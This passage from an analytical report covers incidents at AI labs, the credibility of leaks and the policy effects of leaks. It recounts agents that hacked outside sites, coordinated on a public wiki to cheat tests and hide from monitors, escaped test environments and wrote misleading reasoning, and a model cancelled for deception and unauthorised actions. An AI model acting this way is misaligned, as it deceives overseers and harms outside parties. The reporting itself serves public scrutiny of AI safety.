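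Other labs had similar incidents. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) describes two weeks of disclosures that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic published a report in July on three incidents during its security tests and another in October on unintended actions by its models in tests and internal use. Pistillo and colleagues, who list these cases, write that all of them originated in internal deployment.

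### The German wiki and the government websites

OpenAI was slower to discuss a less serious episode, in which its agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German website for programmers, as a message board for about two months in 2026. Researchers from a group called Nightingale counted more than 15,000 edits, in which agents exchanged tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding from human monitors. The site's moderator noticed the first spam on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one, according to Business Today (2026).

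The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI opened the site. Nightingale inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the messages and shut the agents down. The public learned of this only in September, from Reuters. According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet.

OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it, but did not say when it found out. It called "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident" false, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*. This denial does not address whether executives discouraged employees from talking about what they knew.

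The company also argued that the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for which incidents to report. This argument has some merit, since anyone may edit a wiki and the agents did not need to break in. Independent researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites to communicate, and Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) noted that this did not amount to hacking. But the moderator had lost tens of hours to the episode. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack, whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission did receive a report on the wiki, but would not say when.

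OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website, and on 25 September OpenAI disclosed that they had also used two US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. OpenAI had found no sign that the agents had seen private information or changed anything, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had attempted a crude hack of a Department of Education website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found suspicious activity on the sites of other federal agencies and several states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

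The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, emphasised that the incidents had happened without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI emphasised that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, such as reading official pages to answer a question. Both can be true. Reading a public page does no harm, but if a company does not know which sites its agents are visiting, it also cannot know when one of them tries to break in.

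Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". Slow detection may explain much of the delay, because the company had to search the records of a vast number of agents. It does not explain the delay in disclosing the wiki if employees had known about it for weeks. Outsiders often disclosed incidents before OpenAI did: Hugging Face announced its own break-in, a Modal executive revealed the second victim, and independent researchers found the wiki.

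### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases, far more than the public knew about. In each, a model had done something that outside evaluators would consider a problem, such as getting around a safeguard or leaving a test environment. The figure came from unnamed sources, who thought it could grow.

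The number may overstate the problem. It includes failed attempts, and some cases come from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The labs also run an enormous number of tests. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to leave a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, where the model could not complete the task any other way. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 incidents, though few tests give a model such a strong incentive to leave.

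A count that combines failed attempts in a laboratory with real break-ins is a poor measure of danger. A breakdown by severity would be more useful, with a separate figure for cases that affected outsiders. Altman did say the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event OpenAI had found.

OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A spokesperson said the company had paused before and expected to do so again.

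### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which had come out earlier in September.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press the company cancelled the model because it had done badly in two areas. It showed "higher levels of deception", meaning it tried to conceal what it had or had not done during a task. It also exceeded its instructions by taking actions in other companies' tools and services without asking permission.

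OpenAI had expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, and these faults matter most in such a model. Someone who hands over a long task and comes back hours later depends on the model's account of what it did. If the model went beyond the task and concealed this, the person may never find out.

The cancellation is the best public evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at OpenAI. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, and in response the company cancelled a launch that was only weeks away and that it could have announced at its developer conference the next day. Jain also gave specific reasons, though it would have been easier to mention delays vaguely.

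The decision is weaker evidence that the review works reliably. OpenAI made it at the end of a month of damaging news about its agents, when releasing a deceptive model that exceeded its instructions would have been unusually hard to defend, and it might have decided differently in a quieter month. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, although its own researchers had warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. That may have been a reasonable judgement about a different risk, but it shows that a known safety problem does not always stop a release.

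Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" also implies that OpenAI had a standard for it. The cancellation was the result of a rule if OpenAI set that standard before the tests, but closer to a judgement under pressure if executives saw the results and then decided they were uncomfortable. The public explanations do not show which happened, who made the final decision or whether anyone argued for going ahead.

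In November OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *AI #195*. It came at most two months after the cancellation. OpenAI could have repaired the faults in that time, particularly if they came from a late stage of training, or it could have decided to tolerate more of them. Comparing the two models on the same tests of deception and obedience to instructions would help distinguish these explanations.

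### The argument inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The fullest account of disagreement over unreleased models is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources described these models as far ahead of anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

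The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that had led ChatGPT to flatter its users. A more capable model can find more ways to earn rewards by cheating, including ways around its safeguards. The second concerns monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act, and researchers have relied on reading it to catch bad behaviour. The most advanced internal models reportedly show less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version for the people checking it. OpenAI has acknowledged a milder form of this problem in a released model, GPT-6 Astra. Nolan reported that, in the company's tests, the model's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

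Employees disagreed about whether the problem was fixable. In September, Mills had found people at OpenAI who regarded the Hugging Face attack as a one-off because it involved an unusual test of an unreleased model. Mills had also found security researchers who thought simple fixes would have prevented parts of it. Other employees were less confident, because a safeguard's designers have to anticipate every way around it, and a capable model may find one that no human has considered.

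A second group wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies. A lab could still sell products based on a model's work in business, science or mathematics, while keeping the model itself from criminals and remaining able to shut it down. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and the main model responsible was already internal-only. Keeping a model from customers does not protect outsiders if its developer cannot contain it. Withholding a model would also make it harder for outsiders to examine and give one company sole use of it. In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers raised concentration of power and unseen progress more often than any other concerns.

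Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. That would avoid the weakness in the second proposal, because there would be no new models to contain. The usual objection, which Anthropic made when it dropped its promise to pause, is that less careful competitors would carry on. OpenAI's pauses show that a lab can stop some of its training for a while, but the company chose when to end them.

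Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The fear about profit had some basis, since Anthropic's shares had begun trading five days before the article appeared and OpenAI had filed for its own listing. Both companies therefore had investors who would expect them to sell their best products.

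OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," which is an argument against the second group's proposal. It added that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Axios printed, neither company denied that its internal models were hard to control.

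No published test records support the sources' central claim. Axios did not name the models or report any scores, so readers cannot tell whether "difficult to control" describes something like Opus 5.5, which occasionally tried to leave a closed environment under heavy temptation, or something much worse. Readers also cannot tell how common these views are. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the two companies' staff, some of the sources may have worked elsewhere, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter.

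The claim that the models are powerful is much better supported. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment in October, it agreed that the risk had been low in July mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and these results make that reason less reassuring.

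The companies' leaders had already said in public much of what the sources said anonymously. In September Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Pistillo and colleagues quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Employees and executives therefore seem to agree that the danger is real, but the employees doubted whether executives would make the sacrifices needed to act on it.

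By early December neither company had announced that it would stop training frontier models or keep all of them internal. Anthropic was putting more effort into the first group's approach. On 3 December Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, would concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already used the team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text as part of its monitoring, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

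## How far can leaked and anonymous accounts be trusted?

The Axios report on unreleased models cites more than two dozen people, but readers cannot tell who they are or what they saw. Sworn testimony has since supported some anonymous accounts of the labs, while at least one famous story has mostly not held up. How far to trust a claim depends on the kind of evidence behind it and on whether somebody would have made it even if it were false.

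### Five kinds of evidence

The usual kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. A full document from the time
2. Sworn testimony
3. A document that reporters describe
4. Several anonymous sources
5. One anonymous source

A full document deserves the most trust because nobody can adjust its wording to fit later events, and readers can check a journalist's summary against it. When Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, anyone could see the 60-day deadline and the executives' signatures. But readers also need to know where a document came from. In November 2023 a letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, briefly appeared on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Musk posted it. Its writers accused Altman and Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation". Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the directors never received it. The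 letter may have been genuine, since Sutskever's memo, which was still secret, contained similar accusations. But because its writers were unknown, readers had little more reason to trust it than an anonymous tip.

Documents can also conflict. *The New Yorker* reports that, according to notes made at the time, the OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky voted against the plan for a "capped profit" company. The official minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining. Minutes are normally better evidence than private notes, but they cannot settle a dispute about their own accuracy. Sometimes there is no document to leak. People involved in WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal told the magazine that the firm delivered its findings only orally. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said the briefings had made a formal written report unnecessary.

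Sworn testimony ranks second for reliability, because witnesses risk a perjury charge and face questions from opposing lawyers, but their memories still change. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, who covered the Musk trial live for The Verge, noted that Shivon Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. In court she recalled messages she had earlier said she did not remember, and explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. OpenAI's lawyer replied, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered." Rereading old messages does refresh people's memories, but Musk's lawyers were also representing her, which is a reason for caution about the changes in her testimony.

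Most people learn about testimony from news reports, which can contain mistakes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times reports that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony and is almost certainly right.

Reporters choose which parts of a document to quote. *The New Yorker*, for instance, quoted seven words of Jason Kwon's reply to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, but not the rest of the conversation. A good article also helps readers judge the documents as a whole. *The New Yorker* reviewed Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of documents connected to Dario Amodei, and reported that neither collection contained a "smoking gun".

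When a report relies on a single anonymous source, there is no other account to check for mistakes against. Several anonymous sources are better only if they learned about the matter separately. Journalists may also be inclined to believe anonymous sources. Platformer's writer admitted to being "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that have not happened yet.

Sutskever's deposition was a rare direct test of a sourced report. OpenAI's lawyer read him two sentences from a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey, whom he had not spoken to. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he confirmed that he had been waiting until the board's membership made it possible to replace Altman, but he denied the article's statement that he had expected employees to cheer. Hagey's sources had apparently understood his plan but exaggerated his expectations. Such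 errors are easy to make because colleagues often have to guess what a person expects.

### How much a report should change a reader's mind

Outsiders hear only about the cases that somebody discloses. As an invented example, suppose labs are due to carry out 1,000 safety reviews and improperly bypass 300 of them. Insiders report 40% of the bypasses, or 120. In 10% of the other 700 cases, somebody wrongly reports a bypass through malice or misunderstanding, which adds 70 false reports.

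Before seeing any report, a reader should put the chance of a bypass in a particular case at 30%. After seeing one, the reader can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 ÷ 0.19, or about 63%

If there is no report, the chance that there was a bypass falls only to 22%, because 180 of the 810 unreported cases were bypasses. A report changes the estimate much more than the lack of one does, since most bypasses in this example never become public.

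A second report with the same error rates would raise the chance from 63% to 87% if its source were independent, but would leave it at 63% if its source were repeating the first report.

A company's denial may barely change how likely a report is to be true. Suppose 120 of 190 reports are true, and the company denies 80% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. Of the 159 reports it denies, 96 would be true, or 60%, compared with 63% of all the reports. Of the 31 it does not deny, 24 would be true, or 77%. A refusal to deny a specific claim can therefore be more informative than a denial, although companies sometimes stay silent on legal advice.

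A secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. Again using invented numbers, if 5,000 employees know something and each independently has a 0.1% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one will talk is 99.3%. If only 50 know, it is about 5%.

For this reason, a story that "some employees fear" something carries little information by itself. If only 10% of a lab's 5,000 employees have a particular fear and each of those 500 has a 1% chance of talking, a reporter is again 99.3% likely to hear from at least one. At a large company, a reporter could probably find sources for many different worries, and for the opposite views too. It helps more to know how many people spoke, what jobs they had and whether they had seen the evidence themselves.

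The absence of leaks is weak evidence that something didn't happen if few people would have known about it. If the starting probability of a bypass is again 30% and, for simplicity, nobody makes false reports, silence from 5,000 people who would know about it lowers the probability to 0.3%. Silence from 50 lowers it only to 29%. The absence of leaks is therefore decent evidence about something a whole company would notice, but almost none about what three executives agreed in a meeting or what a small team found in an unreleased model. Outsiders learn less from silence when a lab restricts a project to fewer employees.

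Real employees do not make these decisions independently. A colleague's dismissal can frighten many people into silence, and one person who speaks can encourage others. OpenAI's exit terms stayed secret for years although they bound hundreds of people. The 99.3% figure would have been badly wrong in that case, because the agreements gave everyone the same reason to keep quiet.

### The Q* letter

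About a day after OpenAI's directors agreed to reinstate Altman, Reuters published an explanation for his dismissal, which RNZ carried in full as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023). Two unnamed people said several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they believed could threaten humanity. One of the two said some staff thought a project called Q*, pronounced "Q-Star", might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. Q* could solve mathematical problems only at grade-school level, but its success made the researchers optimistic about what it might do later.

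Reuters could not examine the letter, and the staff who had supposedly written it did not respond, so the story rested on two anonymous descriptions of it. The story's wording also became more cautious. NDTV's version called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman", while RNZ's calls them "key developments before" his removal, which gives only the order of events. Both versions report that the sources considered the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances.

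Denials soon followed, also from anonymous sources. The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI has caused a stir* (2023) cites a person who said that the board had received no letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Platformer also reported that the board had received no such letter. According to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the directors' thinking told The Messenger the same thing and said it was unclear whether anyone had written a letter at all. These denials may not be independent, since few people knew what the directors had received and the outlets could have spoken to the same ones.

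Both sides could be partly right if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the directors. A message Murati sent to staff might help settle this. One of Reuters' sources said that in the message OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter. OpenAI's spokesperson said Murati had only told employees what the media were reporting, without commenting on its accuracy.

Later evidence strongly contradicts the idea that the letter caused the dismissal. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever's memo was about lying and management. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale's review ruled out "the pace of development" as a cause. Toner had also said publicly in 2023 that the directors were not trying to slow OpenAI's work.

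This evidence does not show whether anybody wrote a letter. The Q* project was probably real, since Altman did not deny its existence when asked. Reuters' sources may have described real research correctly but been wrong about its importance to the board. A researcher who worked on Q* could easily make that mistake, because they would have seen the project but not the directors' discussions.

Prominent outsiders kept the speculation going. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*, reports that the investor Marc Andreessen asked online, "what did Ilya see?" Musk, who ran a competitor to OpenAI, answered that something had scared Sutskever enough to make him want Altman fired, but offered no evidence.

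### How the GPT-4 Turbo claim held up

The allegation that Altman misstated a lawyer's view on GPT-4 Turbo's safety review held up better than the Q* story. Its central claim stayed the same from insiders' accounts to sworn testimony. It was also narrower, and the people involved were identified. One of them had written a message at the time, and a lawyer could question another about it under oath.

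But the later versions still depended mostly on Murati. An oath makes a witness more careful about repeating what he heard, but his account is still second-hand. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but later realised he did not know. He called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

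In the invented example, the chance should stay near 63% when Sutskever repeats Murati's claim, and rise only if there is evidence that does not depend on her word. Kwon's own message is such evidence, although Murati supplied the screenshot.

News coverage sometimes overstated the testimony. Peters wrote that Murati testified that Altman "lied to her", which goes further than her one-word answer in court.

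### What Murati's messages show

Murati's account of her own role has held up less well. In March 2024 the *New York Times*, citing unnamed people, reported that she had written Altman a memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) records her reply that the sources were former directors who wanted to make her a scapegoat. She said she had given the board feedback when it asked, but had never supported Altman's dismissal and had "fought the actions aggressively".

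The anonymous report was right on its main point. Murati had helped with Sutskever's memo, and Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had substantially advanced the directors' own concerns. Murati's reply was not clearly false, since giving directors evidence against a chief executive is different from voting to dismiss him. But readers would not have guessed from her reply how much evidence she had given the directors.

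The trial exhibits make Murati's position harder to follow, as Field pointed out in The Verge in May 2026 (*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours on the weekend after his dismissal. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". In the messages that Field quotes, she did not mention that some of those reasons had come from her. She told Altman she hoped Microsoft's chief executive could "help undo this", and told another Microsoft executive that they were "close to having the board resign". Her signature was first on the employees' letter.

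Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had mattered. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner is not neutral, because she was one of the directors and Murati's public support might have helped their decision survive.

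Other evidence supports Murati. In a September 2022 document that she apparently shared with Altman, she complained that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and she asked him to bring concerns about her work to her directly. She wrote this more than a year before the dismissal and long before she had a competing company, so she did not invent her criticisms for the trial. She could also have wanted the directors to make Altman a better manager but not to remove him.

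Her messages therefore give readers more reason to doubt what she said about her own actions than what she said Altman told her. Witnesses often describe other people's conduct more frankly than their own, so it makes sense to judge each claim separately instead of deciding whether a person is reliable in general.

### Who benefits from a disclosure

Competitors have the clearest motive to damage a lab, and some do far more than talk to reporters. *The New Yorker* found that intermediaries directly connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had compensated, were circulating dozens of pages of opposition research on Altman. The files covered companies associated with Altman, contact details for people close to him, and interviews about his private life. One intermediary claimed that someone was tracking Altman's flights and the parties he attended.

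People at competing companies and investment firms also suggested to the magazine's reporters that Altman had sexually pursued minors. The reporters investigated for months and conducted dozens of interviews. They found no evidence for the claim and concluded that it appeared to be untrue. Altman denied it and said he assumed a competitor was trying to prejudice a jury.

Hearing such a rumour from many people doesn't make it more likely to be true if competitors would spread it just as readily about an innocent person. In the invented example, if reports appeared in 10% of both true and false cases, a report would leave the probability at 30%.

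The magazine also could not substantiate allegations of childhood abuse that Altman's sister has made under her own name in a lawsuit. Altman, his brothers and his mother deny them. Failing to substantiate an allegation is a weaker finding than concluding that it appears untrue, because reporters often cannot confirm or rule out private events from decades ago.

Litigants choose evidence that helps them win. Musk's lawyers had reason to present every example of Altman's alleged dishonesty, and OpenAI's lawyers had reason to show how little Sutskever had checked. A trial has an advantage over a leak because both sides can present evidence, but neither has to raise facts that would hurt its case.

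Former employees often have a stake in a competitor, as Murati and Amodei do. Amodei kept notes on Altman and Brockman for years while at OpenAI, so he wrote at least some of them before he had his own company to promote, but he was arguing with both men at the time. Former staff can also have a reason to protect a lab, as Sutskever did through his stake in OpenAI.

Companies and their allies brief reporters too. After Altman's dismissal, his friend Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, passed criticism of the directors to the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Ron Conway, an investor, demanded a public relations offensive. Chris Lehane, who later led OpenAI's global affairs team, blamed the dismissal on a coup by "effective altruists", members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and includes many people worried about AI. The directors stayed silent, so the public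 heard much more from Altman's side. According to a person with knowledge of the conversation, Altman told Murati that his allies were "finding bad things" to damage her reputation. Altman does not recall this.

News organisations can have interests of their own. *The New Yorker* disclosed that its publisher has a content agreement with OpenAI and that both writers of the Altman article are parties to a class action against Anthropic. Neither fact shows that the reporting is biased, but both are useful for readers to know.

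Almost everyone who knows much about a frontier lab has some motive, but a person with a motive may still be telling the truth. A source's motive matters most when nothing else supports the claim.

### Questions to ask about the next leak

- Is the claim that something happened, that an executive knew about it, or that it caused something else? Which of these does the evidence support?
- Did the source see the event or hear about it? Could several sources have heard about it from the same person?
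- If there is a document, who wrote it, who has read all of it, and who chose the quotations?
- Who benefits from the story, and would they have told it even if it were false?
- What exactly does the company deny, and what does it leave alone?
- How many people would know if the claim were true, and what would it cost them to say so?

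## What have the leaks changed?

OpenAI withdrew its exit terms six days after Vox first reported them, and no other leak from a frontier lab has had as clear an effect. But OpenAI said its staff had noticed the clause a month earlier, so it might have dropped the terms even without the leak.

Other effects are harder to trace. Politicians and lawyers look for material that supports what they already want, so those who cite a leak in a letter, bill or lawsuit might have acted without it.

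### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta made its first change before the public knew about the rules, removing the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them in early August 2025. On 14 August, the day Reuters published its article, two Republican senators called for a congressional investigation (Godoy, 2025, *US senators call for Meta probe after Reuters report*).

One of them, Josh Hawley, announced the next day that the Senate subcommittee he chaired would investigate. His letter, published in *Kids Deserve Protection* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), gave Meta until 19 September to produce its safety reviews about minors, its statements to regulators and records of who had decided to change the rules. Such a letter is only a request, and a committee needs a subpoena to force a company to hand over documents.

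Other senators used the leak to support broader demands. A bipartisan group that included Hawley asked Meta to stop targeting advertisements at minors and to spend more on studying how chatbots affect children's development, according to *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*, from Senator Brian Schatz's office. Senator Edward Markey urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. He had made the same request in 2023, and the leak gave him better evidence for it.

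On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. Their letter cited reporting by Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to 404 Media. Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti said in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that the internal document mattered because a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but Meta's leaders had adopted guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". The attorneys general threatened to hold companies responsible but proposed no specific enforcement, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

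Four days later, Meta announced new limits on what chatbots could discuss with teenagers. Singh (2025), in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*, reports that the company also restricted teenagers' access to some AI characters and called these steps temporary while it worked on longer-term measures. Given the timing, the leak very likely caused both the edited rules and the new safeguards.

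The leak probably did not lead to Meta's much larger proposed settlement with 51 attorneys general in August 2026. According to the California Attorney General, that case concerned features of Instagram and Facebook that allegedly encouraged children to use them compulsively. The states had sued in 2023, two years before the chatbot rules leaked.

The settlement does have a link to an older leak. Attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, soon after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed the company's research on teenagers. The settlement came almost five years later, so it may be too early to judge the legal effects of the chatbot leak.

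### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on Friday 20 February 2026 that OpenAI staff had debated whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. By Monday, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had called the company's representatives to Ottawa, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). Ministers met them on Tuesday. Global News (2026) reported that on Wednesday the ministers said they were disappointed that OpenAI had presented no steps to improve safety, and that Solomon gave the company a few days to do so before the government turned to legislation.

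OpenAI sent its written promises on Thursday. O'Leary acknowledged that the meeting had "underscored that Canadians expect continued concrete action". OpenAI had already begun to loosen its criteria for calling the police, but it promised direct contacts with Canadian police at the ministers' request.

In early March Solomon asked OpenAI to recheck the messages it had flagged over the previous year. He also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to assess the company's new procedures, according to the business news site The Logic. The institute had to negotiate what it would receive, including sensitive information about algorithms, Lethbridge News Now reported. On 10 April Solomon said the institute had obtained all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*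 (2026).

Even with this access, the minister did not know everything about the case. In September the magazine *Mother Jones* published what it said were details of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. The article did not describe its sources (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). Solomon's office said he had not known about those specific conversations (Karadeglija, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*, 2026). The institute was reviewing OpenAI's procedures, not investigating the attack, and ministers have good reason to leave evidence to the police. But Solomon was still learning about the case from the press seven months after he summoned the company.

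The day after the *Mother Jones* report, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). On 29 September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. It was unclear whether he meant a new law or a bill the government had already proposed (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

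The existing proposal was Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the Government of Canada (2026) had introduced on 10 June. Under the bill, chatbot companies would have to assess and reduce the risk of exposing users to harmful content, prepare safety plans and answer to a new regulator. But it did not include the duty to report violent content to the police that British Columbia had requested because of the leak. The B.C. government (2026) had wanted "a clear national reporting threshold" for credible threats. Sharma said that Marc Miller, the culture minister, had told her the federal government wanted guidelines on reporting instead, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

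Canada would probably have introduced an online harms bill even without the leak. The government had been consulting on this for years, and an earlier bill had lapsed in January 2025. The earlier bill did not cover AI chatbots, so the news about OpenAI may have helped bring them into the new one, though reports from other countries of chatbots harming users could also explain their inclusion.

A House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on C-34, starting in the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). When Miller defended the bill before the committee, he cited Tumbler Ridge as an example of the consequences of online hate, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The leak had instead raised the question of when a company that has read a user's alarming messages should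 call the police. In early December the bill was still before the committee and that question remained open.

### *The OpenAI Files* and the restructuring

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of concerns about the company's leaders and governance. They drew on legal documents, press reports, open letters and insiders' accounts. Nolan (2025) noted in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had appeared before. The groups wanted stronger governance at OpenAI, which was then trying to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company.

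The collection came out too late to cause OpenAI's main concession. In May, OpenAI had already abandoned its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general let the revised restructuring go ahead in October, with conditions on safety and the makeup of the boards.

*The OpenAI Files* could have influenced those conditions, but the attorneys general had better sources, since they were already reviewing the restructuring and could ask OpenAI for its own records. Deaths linked to OpenAI's chatbot, including the suicide of a young Californian, also gave them a reason to press the company on safety, and they had written to it about those deaths in September 2025.

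That summer OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project as part of the Musk lawsuit. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company wanted the group's communications about the restructuring, including those with journalists and former employees. OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was funding its critics. Johnston said Musk was not funding the Midas Project. The group had also campaigned against the restructuring in other ways, so *The OpenAI Files* may not have prompted the subpoena. But a group that expects to hand over its messages may find it harder to persuade insiders to talk.

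### Lawsuits

Leaks contributed directly to the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, since British Columbia relied on what whistleblowers told the *Journal*. Their influence on other cases against the labs is less certain.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints and many claims similar to those in the states' case against Meta. They suggested that the Meta settlement may have made the attorneys general more eager to bring such cases, which would explain the timing without any leak from OpenAI.

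A month later, four nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of the most advanced AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes their concerns as cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. The nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, sued under California's unfair competition law and argued that several of the companies' practices were unlawful, such as using AI systems to improve AI systems.

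The nonprofits accuse the companies of knowingly building dangerous technology, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes executives' warnings to show what the companies knew. Executives have often given such warnings in public essays and interviews, so the plaintiffs could have made this argument without a leak. They also filed the suit on 12 November, twelve days before Axios reported that employees feared their companies' unreleased models. No court had ruled on the claims when Bot Mutiny reported on them.

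### Did leaks make the public more afraid of AI?

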